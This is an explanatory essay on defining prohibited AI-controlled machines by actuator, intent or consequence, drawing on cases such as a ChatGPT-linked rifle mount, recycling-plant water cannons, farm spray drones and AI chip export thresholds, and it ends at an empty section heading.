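# Defining prohibited AI uses by actuator type, by intent or by consequence

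## Why is it hard to say which AI-controlled machines are forbidden?

Laws, treaties and the contract terms of AI companies all forbid some uses of artificial intelligence. Many of these prohibitions concern physical machines in which software uses data from cameras or other sensors to control an actuator, the part that acts on the machine's surroundings, such as a motor, valve, nozzle, laser or trigger mechanism. Rule-makers want to ban the dangerous machines and allow the useful ones. This is hard because the two often run on nearly the same software. Rule-makers can define a forbidden machine by its actuator, by the purpose of the people who build or use it, or by the harm it could do.

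Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* describes a case from January 2025 that shows the difficulty. An engineer known online as STS 3D built a motorised rifle mount about the size of a washing machine and connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers add spoken conversation with OpenAI's models to their products. In a video, he told the system that they were under attack from the front left and front right, and that it should respond. The mount turned and fired what appeared to be blanks to either side, and a synthetic voice then offered further help.

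OpenAI revoked the developer's access. In a statement that Tangermann quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, the company explained that its policies forbade customers to use its services "to develop or use weapons" or "to automate certain systems that can affect ...".

On the weapons ground, the presence of a rifle is nearly enough to establish a violation. The safety ground doesn't depend on whether a machine is a weapon, and the word "certain" leaves open which systems it covers. Read broadly, it would include a lift, a car or an automatic fire hose. OpenAI didn't have to choose between the two grounds here because a voice-controlled rifle plausibly falls under both, but many machines fall under only one.

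It is also unclear how much OpenAI's model did. Tangermann could not establish how STS 3D had integrated it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* describes the model as turning speech into directions for the machine, such as "turn left", a command that a garden sprinkler could also use.

### The control pipeline

Machines that find something and aim at it run through a series of software steps called the control pipeline. The machine first senses its surroundings with a camera or heat detector, which produces a stream of images or readings. Software recognises an object in that stream, such as a flame or a weed, and tracks the same object from one image to the next as the object or the machine moves. It then aims the actuator by working out where it has to point and turning it there. Finally, the machine acts by opening a valve or moving a trigger.

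Firefly's *Advanced robotic fire suppression for large and open recycling areas* describes a water cannon that responds to fires without an operator or an outside cloud service. Flame detectors monitor each zone of a recycling plant. When one detects a fire, the cannon turns towards it and the valve opens, typically within 15 seconds. The larger model sprays 3,250 litres a minute and reaches 45 metres.

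The SharpShooter, a weed sprayer from the Californian firm Verdant Robotics, does much the same thing on a smaller scale. Its cameras film a patch of ground about a metre by half a metre, and its software picks out weeds mainly by colour, location and texture. Then, according to Farmers Weekly's *Verdant unveils millimetre-accurate Sharpshooter spot sprayer*, "turret-like nozzles" shoot herbicide at them, about 120 shots a second, with 95% of the liquid landing within 5 millimetres of the target. Verdant's chief executive, Gabe Sibley, told Hammerich, in *Verdant Robotics' SharpShooter Doesn't Miss*, that the machine can apply "whatever the farmer wants to load in the gun". His remark is a fair description of the regulatory problem, because the machine aims the same way whatever liquid it sprays.

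Some machines skip a step or involve a person partway through. John Deere (2025) describes See & Spray, a weed-spraying system in which cameras on a long boom spot weeds and the system simply opens individual nozzles along the boom. Quenzel (2025) presents a firefighting system in which software locates fires in data from a drone, and an operator then uses a handheld controller to choose which fire to put out before the nozzle turns.

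If someone replaced the nozzle on such a machine with a gun, it would sense, track and aim much as before. The recognition software would need new training examples, since people do not look like flames or thistles, but its design would stay the same. A regulator could not infer much from the retraining either, because software that finds people in an image can help a machine aim at them or shut it off when somebody walks in front of it. The main difference is what the machine does to the thing it has found.

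### Three kinds of rule and one mount

Whether an actuator-based rule prohibits a use depends on the hardware the AI controls, or on a property of that hardware that an inspector can measure. Under an intent-based rule, it depends on the purpose of the designer, seller or user. Under a consequence-based rule, it depends on the harm the use causes or could cause.

A legislature might consider three rules for a camera-guided mount with three attachments: a water nozzle, a herbicide sprayer and a gun. The actuator-based rule forbids AI control of any gun. The intent-based rule forbids AI control of any machine that someone intends to use to injure people. The consequence-based rule forbids AI control of any machine whose action could seriously injure a person.

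| Use of the mount | Actuator-based rule | Intent-based rule | Consequence-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water nozzle on a fire in a recycling plant | Permits | Permits | Permits if the area is empty or the jet is weak |
| Water jet on a crowd | Permits | Unclear: the user can say the aim is to disperse people | Forbids |
| Herbicide sprayer on weeds | Permits | Permits | Permits if bystanders get no harmful dose |
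| Gun fired at people | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Gun used only to start avalanches | Forbids | Permits | Forbids, unless the whole area within range is clear |

The three rules clearly agree only about the gun fired at people. They would disagree about the STS 3D rifle. The actuator-based rule covers it because it was a gun. Under the intent-based rule, a prosecutor would have trouble showing that its owner meant to injure anyone, since he fired apparent blanks at the walls and rode the mount like a mechanical bull. Whether the consequence-based rule covers it would depend largely on whether "could" includes harm that would happen only if somebody loaded live rounds.

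The crowd case in the table really happened, though without the automation. On 30 September 2010, police in Stuttgart used water cannon against people protesting over the rebuilding of the city's main railway station, and a jet hit a pensioner, Dietrich Wagner, in the face, leaving him partially blind (Fischerkeller and Fähnle, *Blind justice?*, 2014). Five years later a court found that the police had acted unlawfully (The Local, *Stuttgart police found guilty of brutality*, 2015). Dstl (2013), the British government's defence science laboratory, cited the German injury in a review of the medical evidence and concluded that eyes appear particularly vulnerable to high-pressure jets. It added that jets had knocked people over in Turkey and Northern Ireland, which can also cause serious injury.

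A rule about guns misses all of this. There is some authority for adding water cannon to the forbidden hardware, since United Nations guidance on policing counts them among "less-lethal weapons". Geneva Academy's *New Human Rights Guidance on the Use of Less-Lethal Weapons* explains that the ordinary use of such weapons carries a substantially lower risk of death than that of conventional firearms. But the rule would then also forbid the machine in the recycling plant, unless it distinguished that machine from a police water cannon by something measurable, such as pressure. Firefly runs its cannon at around 5 bar and refers to studies that found possible health risks above 12. That figure comes from a company that sells cannons, and pressure alone leaves out how far away the person is standing and how much water reaches them. A 12-bar limit would also combine two kinds of rule, because it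 would be actuator-based in form but its drafters would have chosen the number because of a consequence.

Seven American ski areas use avalanche guns. The National Avalanche Center's *Artillery for Avalanche Mitigation Program* (2025) explains that the US Army lends howitzers to the Forest Service, which authorises the ski areas to fire them at dangerous slopes to set off slides and remove the danger. The guns work in storms and poor visibility and reach ground too steep for workers, and the center considers them more accurate and reliable than any other explosive projectile available. Ski patrollers load and fire them, so an AI-controlled version is hypothetical. Because its purpose would be benign, an intent-based rule would allow it.

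*Utah's avalanche guns are going silent* (Deseret News, 2025) reports that in March 2005 an avalanche shell, fired with good intentions, flew three miles off course and landed in a family's garden in Pleasant Grove, Utah, sending shrapnel into the living room. On that evidence, the consequence-based rule forbids the gun. But not firing also has consequences, since the ski areas in the programme receive an estimated 5 million skier visits each winter. If the legislature weighs the deaths a machine prevents against those it might cause, that cell of the table could change from forbidden to allowed. A real consequence-based rule has to include guidance on making this comparison, which the one-line rule lacks.

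The Army has since asked for its howitzers back, mainly because the guns and their supplies are ageing, and fixed towers that set off explosions by remote control are replacing them. Colorado has installed such towers beside a major road tunnel, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *CDOT tests new remote avalanche control equipment near Eisenhower Johnson Memorial Tunnels*. A ban on AI-controlled guns would not cover an AI-controlled tower. The hardware rule is crude, but it works fairly well here because a tower drops its charge on the slope below and cannot fire a shell into a building three miles away.

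### Why every rule misfires somewhere

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives a general account of these misfits. A rule is a generalisation made for a reason, which Schauer calls its background justification. For example, a legislature wants only responsible people to drive, so it sets a minimum age of sixteen. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases that its makers didn't want to catch, and under-inclusive when it misses harmful cases that they did. The age limit is both, because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless adults to drive. The ban on AI-controlled guns is also both, because it covers the avalanche gun and misses the water jet used on the crowd.

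An over-inclusive rule is usually easier to correct afterwards than an under-inclusive one. Schauer observes that an official who lets the guide dog in seems to claim less power than one who stretches the sign to cover bears, although he adds that this depends on which official mistakes one fears more. An inspector could probably excuse the avalanche gun with little objection. Punishing a police force for its water cannon under a rule about guns would look like inventing a new law and applying it retroactively, so an under-inclusive rule usually has to be rewritten. Exemptions are also risky, because people with worse aims can describe their own machines in the same terms.

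Lawmakers could skip the generalisation and let officials apply the reason behind it directly. Schauer compares two instructions to a police officer. If she may ticket only people driving faster than 55 miles an hour, she measures speed and has no say over what speed is unlawful or whom to excuse. If she is told to "ensure safe driving", she decides nearly everything. Lawyers call the open instruction a standard and the precise one a rule, in the narrow sense of the word. A standard can fit each case better if the person applying it judges well, but drivers have to guess what that person will think.

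Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, and an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore typically take more work to write, while standards tend to take more work to apply, both for people deciding what they may do and for whoever judges them later. If a rule takes an extra amount of work *C* to draft and saves an amount *s* each time somebody applies it, the savings match the extra work after *C*/*s* applications. A rule makes sense when thousands of manufacturers have the same question about the same nozzle. A standard may be better for a machine that nobody has seen before, because no drafter would have thought to write a rule for it. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find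 out what it requires.

OpenAI's ban on automating "certain systems that can affect personal safety" is a standard. A firm that wanted to have a language model control a water cannon could not tell from those words whether the ban applied. The ban on weapons is more definite, at least for obvious weapons such as rifles.

A precise rule can be complicated. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. "No guns" is a simple rule and "no automatic jet above 12 bar within 45 metres of a person" is a more complicated one, but a manufacturer can check either before building anything. Drafters can therefore reduce the number of cases a rule fits badly by adding detail, without leaving the decision to a judge, if they are willing to do the work and their readers are willing to follow it. Detail is easiest to add to actuator-based rules, because barrels and pressures can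 be measured. Rules based on intent or consequence usually leave more to judgement.

### Bans and conditions

All three rules in the table are bans, and a ban is a blunt way to deal with a machine that is dangerous only some of the time. Rule-makers can also permit a use with conditions. Amnesty International's *Water cannon* (2024) recommends both approaches for the same equipment. It calls for an explicit prohibition on using the jet against peaceful protesters. For other uses, it calls for a prior review of whether police need the cannon at all, independent testing, and clear instructions and training.

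Avalanche guns have been subject to conditions from the start. The Army owns the guns and leases them to a public agency, which oversees the training and buys the ammunition before a ski patroller fires anything. An early condition was stricter and worked badly. When the Utah National Guard brought a howitzer to the Alta ski area in 1952, the military insisted that only soldiers fire it. The soldiers were based in the valley and often could not get up the mountain when it snowed, which was when the ski area needed them. Monty Atwater, the snow ranger who had persuaded the Guard to bring the gun, broke the rule and fired it himself a few times. The Forest Service disciplined him, Deseret News reports, and the Army then changed its policy to let snow rangers, and later ski patrollers, do the firing.

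The first condition people propose for AI-controlled machines is human involvement, but its effect depends largely on what the human has to do. In Quenzel's system, a person chooses the target every time. Requiring the same of Firefly's cannon would remove most of the reason to buy one, since it is meant to put water on a fire during an unstaffed night shift, when the first seconds can decide the outcome. Requiring a person who can stop the machine and a pressure limit that the software cannot override would interfere much less. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* combines the two approaches in roughly this way. It bans weapons work outright and, for other hardware that could hurt people, requires a human able to stop it and safety limits independent of the AI model. Under such terms, the mount could keep its water nozzle and sprayer but would lose the gun, and probably the avalanche gun as well.

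## How do export-control lists draw the line by hardware, and how do people get around them?

Export-control lists are some of the most detailed attempts to define dangerous goods by their hardware. They describe, by technical properties, the goods, software and technical knowledge that an exporter may need a government licence to send abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Commerce Control List for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. The State Department keeps a separate Munitions List for weapons. Neither list restricts how people use a machine inside the country, and officials rarely ban the export of a listed item outright. Instead, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials consider the buyer, the destination and the use.

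Many entries depend on a date or a measurement. *The Commerce Control List*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), covers most rifles but not paintball guns or rifles made before 1890. The Munitions List, also in the eCFR, covers flamethrowers with an effective range of at least 20 metres, which an inspector can check without knowing anything about the owner.

### How an item gets its number

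An exporter first looks up the item's Export Control Classification Number, a five-character code. In 9A120, which covers certain drones, the 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion, the A for equipment and its parts, and the 1 for the reason for control, which is missile technology. The last two digits distinguish the entry from neighbouring ones. The Federal Register notice *Revisions, Clarifications, and Technical Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017) corrected a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security that had identified the reason for control as the second "digit" in one paragraph and the third in another.

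The exporter then checks the reason for control against a chart of countries. Missile technology controls apply to nearly every destination, while anti-terrorism controls apply to only a few. An item that falls under the regulations but matches no entry gets the label EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

Most of the reasons for control come from three groups of governments. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Australia Group, which has 42 member countries and the European Union, covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for making or spreading them. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a long list of dual-use goods. None is a treaty. The members of each group agree on a common list by consensus, and each member then writes it into its own law.

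National control lists closely copy the lists agreed by the multilateral regimes. After the missile regime's 2017 meetings in Dublin and Stockholm, BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations Based on the 2017 Missile Technology* (2018) amended seventeen American entries to match. A later rule, reproduced by Justia (2020), even reworded an entry on ground vehicles because the Wassenaar members had chosen "not specified by" over "other than those specified by". An exporter in one member country can therefore expect much the same line in another. But the shared lists are slow to change because any member can hold up a revision, and Russia belongs to both the missile regime and Wassenaar.

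Entry 2B997 comes close to describing the control pipeline itself, since it covers robots that can use real-time sensor feedback to generate or modify their own programs. BIS controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporting them to most countries requires no licence on that ground. The heavier controls depend on what the machine carries or how far it travels, which makes them a clear example of the actuator-based approach.

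### What "specially designed" means

A list of weapons and sensitive machines also has to specify which of their parts it covers. A missile's screws would need a licence if the list covered every part, but if it covered only parts intended for missiles, makers would deny that intention. Many entries therefore cover an item only if it is "specially designed", a phrase that has had a long legal definition since October 2013.

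Under the "peculiarly responsible" criterion in BIS's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool*, a complete machine is specially designed if its development gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for reaching the performance or function described in the entry. BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* explain that this is the entire definition for finished machines, so it alone determines whether a machine is on the list, regardless of what the designer hoped to sell it for.

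The definition first takes in any part, accessory or software for use in or with a listed item, and then releases several groups of them. These include screws, washers and similar fasteners, as well as any part that has the same function as, and an equivalent form to, one already in production for an unlisted product. The terms are broad, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) explains "accessories" with the example of a riding lawnmower, whose accessories include the bag for cut grass and the sun canopy.

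The remaining releases bring purpose back into the rule. Under the parallel definition for military goods in the eCFR, a part is released if its maker developed it for general use, "with no knowledge for use in or with a particular commodity". The maker must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. This is a sensible way to handle intent in a hardware rule, because a firm cannot easily fabricate old documents once an export is questioned. But it also favours firms that keep good records, and a well-advised firm can write documents that support a release at the start of a project.

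Other entries in the Commerce Control List, the most developed hardware list, mix hardware more casually with purpose or type of buyer. One covers certain sealed laboratory cabinets "regardless of its intended use", but the same sentence exempts those specially designed for nursing infected patients. The shotgun entry excludes equipment for slaughtering or tranquillising animals. For a shotgun with a barrel of at least 24 inches, one of the licence requirements depends on whether the buyer is a police force.

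### A farm drone measured against the list

The Agras T100, a crop-spraying drone, shows how much a product's classification depends on which measurement the drafters choose. Its manufacturer, DJI, is Chinese, so American rules would matter mainly to someone exporting it from the United States. An American-built drone with the same specifications would get the same classification.

Entry 9A012 covers non-military drones with long endurance. Entry 9A120 covers drones outside 9A012 that have an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres and can either navigate by themselves or fly under control beyond the operator's sight. Entry 2B352 includes spraying systems specially designed or modified for aircraft and drones, if they exceed a given flow rate while producing droplets below a given size. The size is a volume median diameter, the diameter at which half of the liquid is in smaller droplets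 and half in larger ones.

The specifications in the table come from DJI, except the flight times, which come from the retailer Global Drone HQ's page *DJI Agras T100*.

| Entry and property | Legal threshold | Agras T100 | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9A012, endurance | 1 hour, or 30 minutes if built for gusts of 46.3 km/h | 9–13 minutes loaded, up to 23 empty | No |
| 9A120, flight control | Navigates by itself or flies beyond the operator's sight | Follows a planned route and steers round obstacles | Yes |
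| 9A120, tank | More than 20 litres | 100 litres | Yes |
| 2B352, flow rate | More than 2 litres a minute | Up to 30 or 40 litres a minute | Yes |
| 2B352, droplet size | Median below 50 microns | 50–500 microns | No |

9A120 covers the drone because its tank is five times the limit. On the published figures, 2B352 does not cover its sprayer. The flow rate is at least fifteen times the limit, but the entry also sets a droplet-size condition, and the published droplet range stops exactly where the control begins. A brochure would not settle a dispute, so an exporter this close to the line would want to measure the droplets by one of the two laser methods the entry names.

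The drone is a farm machine, and a note to 9A120 gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol, so its drafters knew that the entry covered such machines. The drone is still on the list for missile technology reasons. The Federal Register (2026) states that a drone comes under missile controls if it can fly at least 300 kilometres or has a dispenser above 20 litres. The T100 falls far short of the distance test, since it would cover only about 19 kilometres at its top speed of 13.8 metres a second in the 23 minutes it can stay up empty.

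Smaller machines escape both entries. A drone sold by Dominion Drones has a 10-litre tank, and its four nozzles together spray about 1.7 litres a minute in droplets of 130 to 250 microns. The Agras T25, as described by the retailer heliguy, carries 20 kilograms of spray, which is 20 litres if the spray is water, and the entry covers only capacities above 20 litres. The match may be a coincidence, since 20 is a round number. The T25 can also carry a 35-litre hopper of pellets for spreading. The note defines an aerosol as "particulate or liquids" to be dispersed in the atmosphere, and an exporter could reasonably wonder whether that includes fertiliser pellets falling on a field. This vague definition makes the numerical threshold less useful.

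Officials considered widening the sprayer entry in 2018. *BIS Proposed Expansion of Export Controls of Spraying and Fogging Systems*, a client note from the law firm Kelley Drye, warned that the change could affect agriculture and other industries, and BIS asked for comments on how far the new wording described items in normal commercial use. In August 2026 the thresholds for complete systems were still those of 2018. The entry also has an exemption based on consequences, for sprayers that the exporter has demonstrated cannot deliver biological agents.

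By contrast, the American government has loosened its controls on 9A120 drones. Until January 2026, an American firm typically needed an individual licence to export such a drone anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The new rule lets firms send it to a wider group of allies under a licence exception, with notification and reporting, provided that it cannot carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. BIS conceded in the rule that export controls "have not kept pace" with the commercial drone market. It kept the 20-litre threshold but changed who could buy the drone. This makes the list less over-inclusive by adding information about the buyer that measuring the drone could not provide.

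### Controls on things that are not on the list

A buyer with bad intentions can also use unlisted goods, so governments add intent-based rules called catch-all controls. These cover any item if the exporter knows of a forbidden use or user, or if the government tells them of one. Most of the American ones are in Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations. Under section 744.4, for instance, an exporter needs a licence for any item under the regulations if they know that somebody will use it to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The small spray drone with the 10-litre tank would then need a licence, even though the machine is the same.

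The rule then depends on what "know" means, and the American definition goes well beyond certainty. The arms-traffic regulations, quoted in FindLaw's *Specially designed*, define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise, and the Commerce rules use nearly the same wording. A court or an official may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts, or from wilful avoidance of them, such as declining to open a customer's email. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, including a product that does not suit the buyer's business, such as several sophisticated lasers for a small bakery.

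The government can also impose a licence requirement that doesn't depend on what the exporter knows. In an "is informed" letter, BIS tells a named company that it now needs a licence for a given item, destination or customer because of the risk of a forbidden use. The company then needs the licence whatever it believes about its customer. The letter makes a vague duty precise for the firm that receives it, but other firms may not know it exists. That is a serious drawback, because much of the value of a published rule is that everybody can read it.

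Article 4 of EU Regulation 2021/821 works similarly but leaves less for the exporter to decide. An exporter of an unlisted dual-use item needs authorisation if the national authority has informed it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that could deliver them, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that is aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. Catch-all controls resemble the general purpose criterion in weapons treaties, which bans toxic agents except for permitted purposes, but they are narrower because they allow exports by default.

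Catch-all controls cover items that lists miss, but violations are much harder to investigate. A customs officer can check whether a tank holds more than 20 litres, but investigators must rely on emails and witnesses to establish whether an exporter was aware of a high probability that the buyer was lying, often years later and in another country.

### Chips built just under the threshold

The best-documented case of gaming, which means satisfying a rule's wording while defeating its aim, involves the processors that train and run AI models. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for sending the most powerful ones to China. A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The processing score was the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number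 of bits in each operation. The speed of links between chips matters because AI developers train large models on thousands of processors at once.

Nvidia's A100 performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia had a version for the Chinese market, the A800, with the same processing score but links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. It did the same with the faster H100, creating the H800 for China. All of this was legal. Chinese developers needed somewhat more time or better engineering to use many chips together, but each chip could still perform as many operations a second as the original.

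The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and required a licence for any chip with a score of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800. To stop makers from selling many small chips in place of one large one, the department also controlled chips with lower scores if their performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, was high enough. For chips in the middle range, the control began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

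Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Dividing that by its area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of about 2.9. The H20 therefore fell just short of both sets of thresholds for control.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 thresholds? | Covered by the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
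| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 was much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but could move data in and out of its memory faster, which helps when a developer is running a finished model. The thresholds did not measure memory speed. In April 2025, after the list had failed twice, the government fell back on a catch-all control and told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence for the H20 and for anything that matched its memory or link speeds. Nvidia told investors that the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer, and that it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. Three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

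Whether Nvidia did anything wrong depends on what a threshold is for. On one view, it defines exactly what a firm may sell, and a firm that stays within it has done what the government asked. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, disagreed in December 2023, warning chip companies that if they redesigned a product around the line to allow AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her reaction is understandable, but it removes much of the certainty that justifies using a number. If officials treat a chip at 95% of the limit as a violation of the rule's intent, the real limit is lower and nobody outside the department knows where it is.

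The thresholds did reduce what Nvidia could openly sell. Cutting a chip's performance score from 4,992 to 2,368 halved the arithmetic it could do, so a buyer who wants the same total must pay for more chips, power and links. A threshold can therefore be useful even when sellers design chips to fall just under it, provided it limits something the buyer needs. Limiting arithmetic became less useful as developers used more of their computing to run models and less to train them.

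### False destinations, aliases and subsidiaries

Manufacturers can redesign an item to avoid the controls, but buyers more often leave it alone and lie about where it is going. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that, according to prosecutors, had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips to China and other forbidden destinations. Some buyers claimed to be acting for customers in the United States or in third countries such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented company, and the shipping papers misdescribed the goods.

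Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mainly because so little of the smuggling can be observed.

The problem is worse for cheap components, because many of them were never on a list. CNN reported in January 2023 that Ukrainian investigators had removed 52 components from an Iranian-made Shahed-136 attack drone that had come down in Ukraine, and that 13 American companies appeared to have made 40 of them. This does not show that the companies broke any law, or even that they knew the buyer. Such drones use ordinary electronics that distributors sell by the thousand for civilian products. The same processor can be used in a tractor, and a threshold low enough to cover it would require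 licences for much of the electronics trade.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom responded with another list, of 50 customs codes for goods that Russia's weapons makers particularly needed, so that banks and customs officers would know which shipments to question. The list is meant more to direct suspicion than to define dangerous items, and it suits the case fairly well.

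The July 2025 penalty against Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design software and hardware, concerned the buyer's identity. In 2015, BIS had put one of Cadence's customers, China's National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List, citing its work on supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive simulations. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on that list. Cadence and its Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under its alias, Central South CAD Center. Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, including a $95 million civil penalty from the Commerce Department.

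Prosecutors could show knowledge because employees had written it down. After the listing, a manager told colleagues to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. A more careful company would have left less evidence. The case is only a modest success for intent-based enforcement, because the sales ran from 2015 to 2021 and the penalty came four years after they ended.

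Like a list of thresholds, a list of names can be evaded, and it is easier to set up a new company than to build a new chip. BIS tried to address this in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions on listed organisations to any company in which they held at least 50%. It then suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of the US-China trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, which gives the truce more time, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026). As of early December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm is not automatically under the same restrictions, although an exporter who knows that the subsidiary will pass the goods to its parent still needs a licence.

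### Why governments keep using lists

The best argument for lists, despite the evasion, is that most exporters are not smugglers. A company selling a spray drone can check its tank size against the list and know before signing a contract whether it needs a licence, without having to guess what an official will later think of its customer. Kaplow's case for precise rules applies well here because thousands of firms in dozens of countries classify their goods against nearly the same text.

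Lists also make violations easier to prove. Under American law, the government can fine a company for exporting a listed item without a required licence even if the company did not realise the item was listed, whereas most catch-all cases require proof of knowledge. A customs officer cannot measure a chip's processing score by looking at the box, but can compare its declared classification with the model number and the invoice. The chip smugglers had to print false labels and write false papers, which are evidence against them. They would not have needed to do so if the law had depended only on the buyer's intent.

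An overly broad rule also does less harm if it requires a licence than if it imposes a ban. BIS expected its easing of the drone controls to save exporters 30 licence applications a year, or about 15 hours of form-filling nationwide at its estimate of 29.4 minutes each. That figure leaves out the wait for an answer and the sales lost to other suppliers in the meantime, which probably matter more. Still, a farmer abroad can get the drone after a delay, but couldn't get it at all under a ban on drones with large tanks.

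The remaining criticism of numerical thresholds is that they go out of date. A threshold reflects the technology at the time it was set, and interested parties start working around it almost immediately. The 2022 chip thresholds lasted a year. The 20-litre drone threshold has lasted much longer, perhaps because farmers and their suppliers have less reason to fight it, but its drafters did not foresee that drones with hundred-litre tanks would become common in farming. Lists work better for hardware that changes slowly, and AI has so far relied on hardware that changes quickly.

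### When nothing crosses the border

Customs officers inspect physical goods, so they have nothing to check when a company rents computing power in another country. For years, Chinese firms could use restricted American chips this way, as long as the machines stayed in a country such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop firms from using these rentals to get around the limits on physical shipment.

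Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a rule that requires a licence for advanced computing items in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This is an end-use control, so the same chips can be treated differently depending on who uses them. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, also adds licence requirements for sending such items to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers headquartered in the US. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects the rule to bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. Export controls on hardware usually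 use numerical thresholds, but "significant" is a qualitative standard, and data-centre operators will have to find out what it means.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed drawing the line differently, with export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but exempts access through websites, apps, online software services and programming interfaces, which let one program call another over the internet. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. A foreign firm could keep sending questions to a restricted model on a server in China, but installing the same model on a server abroad might require a licence.

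The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep control of the technology, because a company that answers requests from its own servers still holds the model and can change it or cut off a customer. It makes much less sense as a way to prevent harmful uses, which the commerce ministry gave as part of its reason, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. Someone who wants malicious software needs the output and may not care where the server is. A motorised mount that took its commands from a Chinese model over the internet would also be exempt, whether it held a hose or a rifle, because the draft regulates where the model is and leaves the actuator to other laws.

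Some entries also depend on how a technology was made or who uses it, rather than on measurable properties. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the wider draft adds 14 technologies to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one, across AI, biomedicine and solar power. The proposed prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. An inspector could not identify the training data or the agent's customer by testing the model. Even a government drafting a new technology list for AI has therefore used criteria other than technical performance.

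Officials describe the draft as routine trade management aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. People outside China had been using DeepSeek's models for well over a year by then.

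## Do bans on arming robots and drones work?

Export controls mostly don't restrict domestic use of a machine. Some laws take the hardware approach further and ban attaching weapons to robots or drones. Drafters of these laws still have to define a weapon, and they usually exempt some people, such as bomb squads or soldiers.

In July 2015 a Connecticut teenager, Austin Haughwout, posted a video of a home-made drone firing a handgun in the woods, and the local police could not find a law he had broken. Three years later, Congress made it illegal to operate a drone "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" without authorisation from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The ban is in section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

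### A definition from the courthouse door

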